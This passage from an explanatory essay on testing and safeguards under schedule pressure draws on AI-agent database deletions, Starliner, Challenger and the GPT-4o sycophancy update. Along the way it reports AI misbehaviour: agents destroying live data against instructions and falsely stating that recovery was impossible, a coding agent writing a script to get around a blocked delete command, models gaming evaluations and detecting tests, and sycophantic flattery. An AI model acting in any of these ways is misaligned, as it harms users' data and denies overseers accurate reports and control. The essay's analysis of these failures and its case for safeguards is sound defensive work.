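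| Accident | Missing safeguards | One that would have sufficed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | A separate live database; a freeze that the platform enforced; a check on the agent's statement about recovery | A separate live database |
| DataTalks.Club | A separate project; a state file stored centrally; permission requests; protection against deletion; backups outside the database | A separate project |
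| PocketOS | A token limited to web addresses; confirmation or an undo period for requests from programs; backups the customer could restore | An undo period |

### Why a written instruction is a weak safeguard

Lemkin and Crane had both told their agents not to take this kind of action. A written instruction becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next command, so it is not a safeguard independent of the model whose mistakes it should prevent. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

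Instructions also have gaps. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code. The rule did not explicitly cover deleting a storage volume, which is not a git command. A person would probably apply the rule anyway, but an author who relies on that leaves the most dangerous case open to interpretation.

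News reports emphasized the agents' own explanations, that Replit's agent had "panicked" and Cursor's had guessed. A model generates such an explanation afterward, as a plausible answer to an angry user, so it doesn't reliably show why the agent acted as it did. The log of commands is much better evidence of what happened.

An instruction can still make a mistake rarer. Suppose a model obeys a rule 999 times out of 1,000 when breaking it would help finish the task. Over 1,000 independent occasions, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent. A model that broke the rule a tenth as often would reduce that to about 10 per cent. But one violation may be enough to lose the database, and a vendor with thousands of customers would still see violations regularly.

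Blocking particular commands is stronger because a program enforces the block. But an agent can often reach the same result another way. Grigorev describes a post about a user who had blocked the usual command for deleting files, after which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote a short program that deleted them. Prisma, which makes database tools, found that its error messages named the option that overrides the warning. It links such a bypass to a case where a request to add one field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed to the live database.

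### Why frequent approval requests fail

Many coding agents can ask the user for approval before running each command. If an agent asks 100 times a day and one request in 5,000 is dangerous, the user sees a dangerous one about every 50 working days, after thousands of harmless ones. This is likely to cause automation complacency and the habit of the Therac-25's operators, who pressed the key to proceed after most faults. Users can also turn the requests off, as Grigorev had.

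He was watching when the agent proposed "destroy", though, and a formal request might not have changed his mind. The command is the same two words whether the state file lists a few duplicates or a company's entire infrastructure. A useful request would have listed the resources about to be deleted, including the live database.

Users find it easier to take approval requests seriously when they get fewer of them. If an agent can work freely on a test copy and needs approval only for irreversible actions on the live system, the user might get one request a week. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with the means available, so the same action can be reversible on one system and irreversible on another. At Railway, whether an action could be undone depended on whether it was requested through the website or by a program.

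### Setting limits outside the model

The team's first job is to separate the test system from the live one, including the credentials for each. Separate databases are not enough. Grigorev had one for development and one for live use, but the same state file listed both, so one command deleted both. PocketOS had a test system, but a token on the same machine gave access to the live one. Grigorev thinks separate cloud accounts are right for a team but too much work for one person. Separation also slows development. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a Replit customer calls the separation "a little annoying" and asks how to go back. One reply explains how to connect the live app to the test database, which would undo the protection.

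Next, someone should find every credential the agent could read, including old ones in forgotten files, and check what each allows. The safest place for a live credential is a machine on which no agent runs. Where an agent needs live access, its credential should cover only the task and expire soon afterwards. Railway's newer connection for agents works roughly this way. The user logs in through a browser and chooses the projects, and no token stays on the disk. Creating and renewing more credentials takes time. Some services don't offer narrow enough ones, as Crane found, and a team may then have to make the change by hand.

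Irreversible actions on live systems need confirmation through a channel the agent cannot use, such as a message to someone's phone. Crane suggests that a user should type the volume's name, but an agent could do that too unless the service collects the name somewhere the agent cannot reach. Requiring confirmation would make automatic scripts stop and wait for a person, even in the middle of the night. This may be why Railway chose an undo period instead, since its customers' scripts rely on requests running immediately. An undo period helps only if somebody notices the loss in time and the agent's credential cannot shorten the period. It cannot reverse an e-mail or a payment that has already gone out. A way to recover a deleted database may also not restore deleted rows. Replit can recover a removed database for seven days, but customers need a separate procedure to restore rows or tables.

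Backups should be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access. Grigorev now exports a copy every night to separate storage that Terraform does not manage. The copy is still in the same AWS account, so an agent with full access to that account could delete it, though he has added settings that make this harder. If a small team can adopt only one of these measures, a separate backup is probably the best choice, because it also helps after a hardware failure or a person's mistake.

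The team also has to test restoring its data before it needs to. Every night, Grigorev's system builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to check that it works. The system then stops the new database, so he pays only for storage. This check doesn't prove that all the data is correct, but it would have revealed a missing backup within a day. Lemkin could have learned from one test restore that his agent's statement about recovery was false.

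Grigorev at first went further and stopped the agent from running any Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and types the commands himself. That gives up some of the time the agent saved, and he says in the interview that he doesn't want to return to working without an agent. He would prefer a process in which the agent cannot reach the live database.

### Looking for a deadline

None of the three owners mentions a deadline. Lemkin's project was a self-imposed experiment. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, he recalls working nights and weekends, but he describes this as an obsession and says security was an afterthought. Grigorev had planned to move his website gradually. He was working late in the evening and was impatient to finish a tedious clean-up, but he names no penalty for waiting until morning. Crane calls his agent's task routine. He had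 little reason to discuss his own schedule in a post where he blames two suppliers, so his silence is weaker evidence that he had no deadline than the other two accounts are.

Convenience and ignorance better explain the missing safeguards. Grigorev was warned but turned down a separate project to save a few dollars, accepting a risk whose size he had not examined. Lemkin did not know that his app had a single database, and Crane did not know what his token could do. Their suppliers knew about the single database and the permanent deletions and had tolerated them.

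Crane argues that the industry connects agents to live systems faster than it builds protection for them. He says Railway was promoting its connection for agents the day before the accident. SaaStr reported that Replit's annualised revenue had risen from $10 million to $100 million in about six months. Competition of this kind can lead companies to give safeguards a lower priority even when no one has set a deadline.

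Replit's timing fits that explanation. Plushcap (2025), which summarises company blogs, lists separate databases among the features in a Replit post of 15 May 2025, two months before Lemkin lost his data. Two days after Lemkin's complaint, Masad wrote that his staff had worked through the weekend and begun to introduce separate databases. The work may have been almost finished by then, but the speed suggests that Replit could have introduced them earlier if it had made them a higher priority.

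## Testing in the time available

A limit on what an agent can do, such as keeping it out of the live database, protects against mistakes nobody has seen before. A test helps only if the mistake happens during the test and somebody notices it in time to fix it. Short tests are likely to miss rare mistakes, and simple algebra gives the probability of missing one.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system causes harm in a fraction *p* of its sessions, where a session is one conversation, one journey or one task. If the sessions are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without harm is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After a clean test the tester still doesn't know *p*, but can rule out any value that would have made a clean result very unlikely. By convention "very unlikely" means less than 5 per cent, so the largest value left is the one for which

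(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. At that confidence level, 300 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent, but not a rate of half a per cent.

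An AI assistant that gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 sessions has a chance of 0.9999<sup>2000</sup>, or about 82 per cent, of getting through a 2,000-session test without doing so. If the company then serves 100 million sessions a day, the assistant will give dangerous advice about 10,000 times a day. The true rate could be much higher, because when a test of 2,000 sessions finds no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/2,000, or one in 667. That rate would mean 150,000 dangerous sessions a day.

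| Sessions tested without harm | Highest failure rate still possible | Chance of missing a one-in-10,000 harm | Harms a day still possible at 100 million sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 97% | 1,000,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 667 | 82% | 150,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | Practically none | 1 |

The bound is a worst case, so the real failure rate may be far lower. If one of *n* trials fails, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the team then repairs the fault, the system has changed, and strictly speaking the count of clean trials goes back to zero.

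The rule also assumes that the test sessions resemble real ones, which is hard to arrange. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about behaviour outside the test's setting. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports one reason from a paper that Anthropic published in November 2026. Many safety tests consist of single questions, but a model may answer the first question properly and give way after the user has reframed it several times. If a fault appears only in the tenth exchange of a conversation, 2,000 single questions cannot reveal it.

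### 275 million miles without a death

Human drivers seldom kill anyone per mile driven, so it takes a great deal of driving to test a driverless car's safety against theirs. A 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND sets the human benchmark at about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles on American roads in 2013. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the distance needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a driverless car is at least as safe at 275 million miles without a death. That distance is three divided by the human death rate. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

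A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a one in 20 chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. To have a good chance of passing this test, the car has to be several times safer than human drivers, or the developer has to test it over many more miles and allow for some deaths. RAND concluded that it may not be possible to measure the safety of these cars accurately until many of them are on the road. It saw a case for allowing them early, since they might improve faster and save more lives, but also a risk that a bad crash would turn the public against them.

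Critics objected immediately, including Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, which called the conclusion untenable as stated. The calculation does assume that engineers know nothing about the car except its mileage, when they can also count less serious accidents and simulate the rare ones.

Counting injuries instead of deaths makes the test much shorter. Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, so by the rule of three, the test needs only about 3.9 million miles without an injury. The weakness is that this assumes a car with few injuries will also have few deaths. Most of Uber's crashes before Tempe were rear-end collisions, which gave little indication of how its software would respond to a pedestrian.

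Comparisons with human drivers have since used insurance claims and crashes in which the car was mostly at fault. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a safety engineers' mailing list, warns that such a baseline can mislead if used alone, as can comparing driverless cars on easy roads with human averages that include dangerous roads. The post adds that an overall rate can hide concentrations of risk, for example if a car is safer on average but shifts some danger onto people who were safe before.

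Simulation lets engineers run the same pedestrian crossing thousands of times in a night, varying speed, angle and light, while a test driver might meet a similar case once a year. But engineers can simulate only the situations on their hazard list, and the results are reliable only if the simulator accurately copies the real machine. Boeing discovered that its simulator didn't match the real spacecraft while the spacecraft was in orbit.

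### The tests that go first

When earlier work overruns but the release date doesn't move, the tests at the end of the plan lose the most time. These include tests of the final version and end-to-end runs, which take the whole system through a complete job and can't start until every part is ready. Tests repeated after a repair are also vulnerable because they seem to provide information the team already has. Boeing cut 2,000 hours of this kind of testing on the 737 MAX.

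A schedule that seems to leave plenty of time for testing may not leave enough to repeat the tests after a repair. Suppose a team has ten working days left, its full set of tests takes five, and a repair takes two. If the tests reveal a fault on the fifth day, a repair and a second full run would finish on day twelve. The team must then move the deadline or rerun only the failed test, which can show that the repair worked but not that it caused no new faults.

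Cutting the end-to-end run causes a similar problem. When engineers test a part by itself, they supply the values it would normally get from other parts, so the test can't reveal whether those parts would pass a wrong value.

### Starliner's flight of December 2019

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing built under a NASA contract to take astronauts to the International Space Station. It first flew on 20 December 2019, without a crew, on an Atlas V rocket. As planned, the rocket released it on a path just short of orbit. Starliner was supposed to fire its own engines about half an hour after liftoff to complete the orbit, but it didn't.

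Starliner sets its mission timer from the rocket's computer. It should have read the time during the final part of the countdown, but a coding error made it do so hours earlier, which put the timer out by 11 hours, according to NASASpaceflight (2020), an independent news site. By that timer, the time for the engine firing had long passed, so the software skipped it. Controllers in Houston had trouble with the radio link before they commanded the firing by hand. By the time the capsule was in a stable orbit, it had burned too much propellant to reach the station, and it landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

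In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, the programme manager, John Mulholland, told journalists that Boeing had tested the flight software in segments. A joint simulation with the rocket's maker ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. Another segment began after separation and ran through the engine firing, which worked, presumably because the timer was correct. Neither test therefore caught the timer error. Mulholland said that running the joint simulation "a number of minutes longer" would have exposed it.

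Because of the failure, Boeing searched the rest of the software during the flight and found an error that could have destroyed the capsule. Before re-entry, the crew module drops the service module, which fires its thrusters to move clear. The thruster controller needs one map of its jets for the joined spacecraft and another for the discarded module, but Boeing had included only the first. Without a correction, the service module could have struck the crew module and damaged its heat shield.

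Boeing had also tested this software. The real controller was in New Mexico for an engine test, so the engineers used an emulator that came from other Boeing programmes and lacked the correct map. During the flight the real controller was back in the laboratory, and Boeing reran the sequence on it, found the error and sent a correction to the capsule before re-entry.

Mulholland denied that his engineers had taken shortcuts. A complete run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours of computer time, and the team thought it more logical to divide it. The decision was "definitely not a matter of cost", he said, according to UPI (2020). The figures mostly support him on the timer, since a day of computing is trivial in a programme that was years late, and the engineers needed to simulate only the first half hour or so of flight to catch this error. By his account, the fault went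 unexamined because the team didn't realise how much depended on the timer. Schedule pressure is a more plausible explanation in the case of the controller, since two tests needed the same device and Boeing ran one of them with a substitute instead of waiting. But Mulholland did not say that a deadline had forced the choice.

Reviewers from NASA and Boeing made 80 recommendations, according to NASA, and New Atlas reports that 21 of them concern testing and simulation. Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* highlights an end-to-end test before each flight, using as much of the real flight hardware as possible. In an earlier update, NASA had asked for emulators similar enough to the flight system to expose faults. Boeing promised complete test runs from launch to docking and from undocking to landing.

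### What NASA found about schedule after the 2024 flight

Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time the crew could not move the capsule forward. Controllers got four of the thrusters working again and the capsule docked. NASA later decided to bring it home empty. The astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, had planned to be away for eight to 14 days but returned on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

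In February 2026 NASA released its investigators' report and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The causes included gaps in qualification, the testing that shows a part will work in flight conditions. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, engineers had known since before the 2019 flight that the thrusters might run hotter than their qualification allowed. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. Testing had revealed the problem, but NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without settling whether the thrusters would run too hot.

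The investigators named three root causes: NASA's hands-off approach early in the programme, weak systems engineering at Boeing, and a culture so keen on having two successful suppliers that it accepted more risk. They did not list the schedule as a root cause, but they wrote in the report's executive summary that "persistent proximity to launch" over several years created a stressful environment and restricted the work on reducing risk (quoted in SpaceQ, 2026). In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, cited more than 30 launch attempts and "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Michigan Public, 2026).

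The deadline pressure was unusual. Five years was probably enough time for any thruster test that NASA or Boeing could have wanted, but for most of that period the team expected to launch within six months and had no good moment to start a test that would take eight.

NASA's inspector general gave the schedule more weight in June 2026. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* explains that NASA was overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience, and therefore accepted unrealistic dates. Those dates led to shortfalls in hardware, software, propulsion and flight simulator testing. The auditors also mention "pressure to adhere to this aggressive schedule", a phrase Howell (2026) quotes in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*. Even in this account, the schedule is an intermediate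 cause that resulted from NASA's overconfidence.

### Days instead of months for AI models

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time testers had to check new models for dangerous abilities. They had six months with GPT-4, its main model of 2023, but only days with its new model o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats a current tester's view that the company should be more cautious as its models improve. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that, according to the sources, OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

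The sources also had two complaints that weren't about the length of testing. First, they said OpenAI had promised to give models extra training on, for example, biological data, to see how dangerous somebody else could make them, but had done this only with older and weaker models. Second, they said it ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, and then released a later version. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks.

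The comparison between six months of testing and a few days is less exact than it looks. Some of the six months presumably went on inventing tests that OpenAI could reuse, and the rule of three depends on the number of trials, which a computer can run quickly. Neither City AM nor The Decoder links a particular harm to the shorter tests. The complaint about testing earlier checkpoints is stronger, because only a test of the final version can confirm that it is nearly identical to them.

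Anthropic tested several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 from the training process, as well as the release candidate, for dangerous abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 is the model that ran the agent in the PocketOS accident. Anthropic used the highest score that any version achieved, which is a cautious rule because higher scores indicate more dangerous abilities.

Outside testers depend on what a company lets them see. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report it had publicly promised for such models, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). A spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release. Without the report, nobody outside Google could apply even the rule of three, because they didn't know *n*, the number of tests.

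By July 2026 the time pressure on testing had spread beyond one company. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they get days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get. Several groups often share one connection to the model with a usage cap, so they run out of requests before they can finish a large test. Harder tests also cost more. To make a realistic hacking test, one company that builds evaluations would have needed to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, says the windows are short and access is limited because companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

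A week before that article, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model can do harm during training or internal tests, so outside testing should start then rather than shortly before release. Starting earlier would also ease some of the time pressure in the last few days.

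OpenAI has since moved partly in that direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each stage of development and says the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, one of which, Apollo, will have six people working inside the company for four months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. The US government asks for access up to 30 days before a release, but companies give it voluntarily, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the terms were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much time the government's testers get.

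### The GPT-4o update

Longer testing helps catch rare failures, but tests can also miss frequent ones. On 24 and 25 April 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times story, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update failed often, but OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it was excessively agreeable. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs, ChatGPT supplied them.

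OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made a model more flattering. The company trains a model partly by rating its answers and adjusting it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. The update combined several changes, including a new rating based on users' clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main rating signal, which had kept flattery in check.

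Starliner's segments had also passed separately, but OpenAI did test the combined model. The model generally scored well on prepared sets of questions, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its written rules for the model discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Managers weighed the good results against the testers' unease and released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

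More users in the A/B test would not have helped. The test measured approval, and the fault was that the new version won approval in a bad way, so a larger sample would have made the wrong conclusion look firmer. The test was also not independent of the training, since both used clicks on the same buttons. A small test in which somebody checked for flattery would have been enough. If the new version flattered people inappropriately in one session out of ten, 30 sessions would have had a 96 per cent chance of including at least one example.

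Accounts differ on whether the model's sycophancy went unexamined or managers knew of it and accepted it. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. A later article in The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found this version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but that management went ahead because users of the new version came back more often.

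Neither account mentions a deadline, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a company under enormous pressure to justify its valuation. They date the first signs of trouble to March, when people began writing to OpenAI's leaders about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. That was before the update, so the update cannot have caused all of the harm.

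OpenAI watched the reactions over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to The Decoder, that version also had sycophancy problems. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its scores are good.

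### Does automation make up for lost time?

OpenAI based its reply to the Financial Times largely on automation, which is a good argument when the failures being tested for are rare. A computer can run 30,000 sessions overnight, which would take a team of people months. Automation also makes it easy to repeat every test after a repair, so a team has less reason to skip them.

The number of sessions can overstate the evidence, though. Suppose a team produces its 30,000 sessions by running 300 scripts a hundred times each. If a failure depends mostly on the script's content, the repetitions add little and the team has closer to 300 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then near 1 per cent, a hundred times higher than the team believes. Writing 30,000 different scripts that resemble real use is slow, and a model that writes them may leave out the same situations the developers did.

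A company can quickly test a system on varied sessions by releasing it to a few users first. If the new system handles 1 per cent of 100 million daily sessions, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 sessions will happen about a hundred times on the first day. This method exposes customers to the harm, and it works only if somebody can recognise the harm in the data. OpenAI's A/B test was a release of this sort.

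Chan says in the Axios article that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to notice when they are being tested, so testers can't be sure how the same model would behave in ordinary use. Running more sessions doesn't help, because models can do the same in those.

Automated tests are quick, but they can also become too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100 per cent on one of Anthropic's standard hacking tests, and the company says its current tests can no longer track progress in that area. Anthropic also had to judge whether the model could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher. It had expected to rule this out if the model scored below a certain level, but the model roughly reached that level. The company therefore relied mainly on the impressions of staff who had spent time with the model, including a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do the job.

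Automation can also weaken the tests themselves. Anthropic reports that its staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it and to analyse the results. A model with bad intentions could have used that access to hide them. Anthropic judged the risk insignificant, partly because it had found no evidence of such intentions. But that finding presumably relied in part on the same software, which makes it a poor independent check, much like the Therac-25 program that both set up the beam and verified it. Anthropic warns that if development schedules stay this tight, teams may accept changes to their test code that they don't fully understand.

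## Deciding whether to release on the planned date

Test results alone are seldom enough to decide whether to release a system. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, its managers had good scores, users who liked the update in the A/B test, and a few uneasy testers, but no agreed way to weigh these against each other. A release condition, which is a result written down in advance that a team must reach before the system goes into use, would have given them one.

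### Writing the conditions first

A usable release condition specifies the test, the version of the system, the passing score, and what happens if nobody runs the test. For an agent that handles a shop's refunds, it might require the final version to complete 3,000 varied sessions without refunding any customer more than they spent. If the test is unfinished on launch day, the agent stays off the live system. Late projects most need the rule for unfinished tests, because they tend to reach the release date with results missing.

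The team has to write the condition before it sees any results, because people can nearly always find a reason to discount a failure. If the agent overpays once in the 3,000 sessions, somebody will notice that the customer phrased the request oddly, but real customers do that too. If the original condition was a bad guess, the team should change it, with a written reason, approval from somebody who isn't responsible for the date, and a new run of the test.

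As with removing a safeguard, one named person should be able to refuse the release without anyone else's agreement. In a committee, each member can assume that another would have objected. A single person may also be mistaken, or may give in after hours of argument. A release condition written months earlier makes refusing easier, because the person can cite it instead of having to win the argument.

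When the evidence about a system's safety is unclear, the release decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The release is delayed if its supporters must show that the system is safe, but goes ahead if objectors must show that it is dangerous. This matters more in hurried projects because they have more unanswered questions. If objectors have the burden, skipping a test also helps the people in a hurry, because it leaves the objectors without evidence.

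### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, but a gap opened at ignition, and cold rubber was slow to spring back and fill it. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, which reported that June on the joint and the decision to launch.

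Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, learned on 27 January that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. That evening they spoke by telephone with NASA staff at the launch site and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. The engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. That was the O-rings' temperature on the coldest previous flight, a year earlier, when more hot gas had leaked past the seals than on any other.

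Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch condition on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. Other participants recalled him asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" His colleague George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for waiting but gave up when the managers stopped responding. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted without the other engineers, and Thiokol recommended a launch. Allan McDonald, its senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation,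 so a superior in Utah signed it.

Boisjoly told the commission that the engineers had been expected "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund similarly testified that in earlier reviews Thiokol had needed to convince NASA that it was ready to fly. He realised only days after the meeting that he had been trying to prove the booster would fail.

The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers couldn't prove with their charts that cold made the O-rings more likely to fail. The charts covered only flights on which gas had damaged or passed the O-rings, and because one of those had been at 75°F, temperature looked unimportant. The commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had some heat damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If damage had been unrelated to temperature, there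 would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged. Thiokol had the records to work this out that night, although the commission had the advantage of knowing where to look. Even the full comparison couldn't show for certain how a joint would behave at about 28°F, which was 25 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. If NASA had been required to prove that the launch was safe, that lack of data would have been enough to stop it.

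Mulloy's complaint had some merit, because NASA did have a written condition for cold. Its rules allowed a launch in air as cold as 31°F, and the air was 36°F when Challenger launched. But the condition applied to the temperature of the air, not the seals. A condition written in advance can be the wrong one, and people can then use it to dismiss an objection it wasn't written to address.

The officials with the final say could have refused to launch, but nobody told them that Thiokol had first advised against it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known. It also described the pressure of the schedule. NASA wanted to reach 24 flights a year and had already postponed this flight three times and called off one attempt. The commission believed that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer.

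### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the launch records and interviewed many of the people involved. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she explains why damaged seals had stopped alarming NASA. She calls the process normalisation of deviance, in which repeatedly departing from the rules comes to seem acceptable because no harm has followed yet.

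The booster's designers intended no hot gas to reach the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. Engineers found in a laboratory test that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed. They concluded that the erosion was within a safety margin, and when it recurred in 1984, they treated it as expected. Vaughan finds that the same sequence occurred repeatedly. A sign of danger appeared, the engineers formally acknowledged it and reviewed the evidence, and officials accepted the risk and launched. The damage they had accepted then became the standard for judging the next flight.

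Vaughan's most disputed claim is that nobody knowingly broke a rule. In December 1982 NASA stopped counting the second O-ring as a dependable backup, so the shuttle needed a waiver to keep flying. Officials signed one three months later. The commission saw waivers as a sign that NASA was neglecting safety, but Vaughan replies that they were an ordinary procedure with its own reviews and signatures. She also argues that Mulloy had no duty to report a disagreement that the contractor had settled by the end of the call, and that managers demanded numbers because NASA's engineers, including those at Thiokol, expected them in any technical argument. In her account, the launch resulted from people following the rules under a pressure to fly so familiar that nobody needed to order a shortcut.

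The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticized the reasoning behind the safety margin. He argued that the rings were not designed to erode, so erosion showed that something was wrong and could not be evidence of safety. Not everyone had come to accept the erosion. In July 1985 Boisjoly had warned his managers in writing that a failure of the joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan's account therefore fits the four years before the launch better than the last evening, when the managers set aside explicit advice not to fly. Under the categories used for Epstein's robot, the people involved accepted the harm, though each believed they were accepting something smaller.

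A release condition can drift in the same way, one exception at a time, unless every exception has an expiry date. It also helps to keep the original expectation on the same page as the current limit, because "up to 0.095 inches of erosion" would have looked strange beside "no gas reaches the rings".

### What a day of delay costs

Waiting can also kill people, if the system would have saved them. A team can compare the two in a formula. Let *b* be the benefit lost for each day of delay and *d* the number of days. Let *p* be the chance that the system has a serious fault, *f* the chance that the extra work finds it, and *H* the harm the fault would do. Waiting is worthwhile if

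*p* × *f* × *H* > *b* × *d*

Suppose a new insulin pump that adjusts doses automatically would save one life every ten days, so *b* is 0.1. The team thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the pump has a software fault that would kill 50 patients before anybody stopped it. If the fault exists, thirty days of testing would have an 80 per cent chance of finding it, and sixty days would have a 95 per cent chance.

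| Plan | Lives lost to the delay | Expected deaths from the fault | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release to everyone now | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Test for 30 days, then release | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Test for 60 days, then release | 6 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Release to a tenth of patients for 30 days, then to everyone | 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

Thirty days of testing is worthwhile, but another thirty would lead to three more deaths and prevent less than one. The limited release is the best option, assuming the fault would become apparent within the month and kill a tenth as many people. With few patients, though, a handful of deaths might not be noticeable.

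The answer also depends heavily on *p*. If *p* is below 7.5 per cent, the 30-day test leads to more deaths than it prevents, and hardly any team can tell a 10 per cent chance of an unknown fault from a 5 per cent one. People who want to release will tend to argue for the lower number, which is another reason to have somebody without a stake in the date make the estimate.

Companies can also misuse the formula by using their own lost revenue as *b*. A patient who can already buy a good pump from a competitor loses little when this one is late. Waiting a few days to launch Challenger would have cost NASA some money and embarrassment, but seven lives were at risk, so even a 1 per cent chance of failure would have justified the wait. The delay would also have helped without any extra work, because the weather would have warmed the joint. Normally, a delay helps only if the team uses the time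 to make the system safer.

### Holding back imperfect cars

RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known argument against waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study of self-driving cars. They compared allowing the cars on sale once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with holding them back until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They tested both policies under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how fast people would adopt the cars and how fast the cars would improve.

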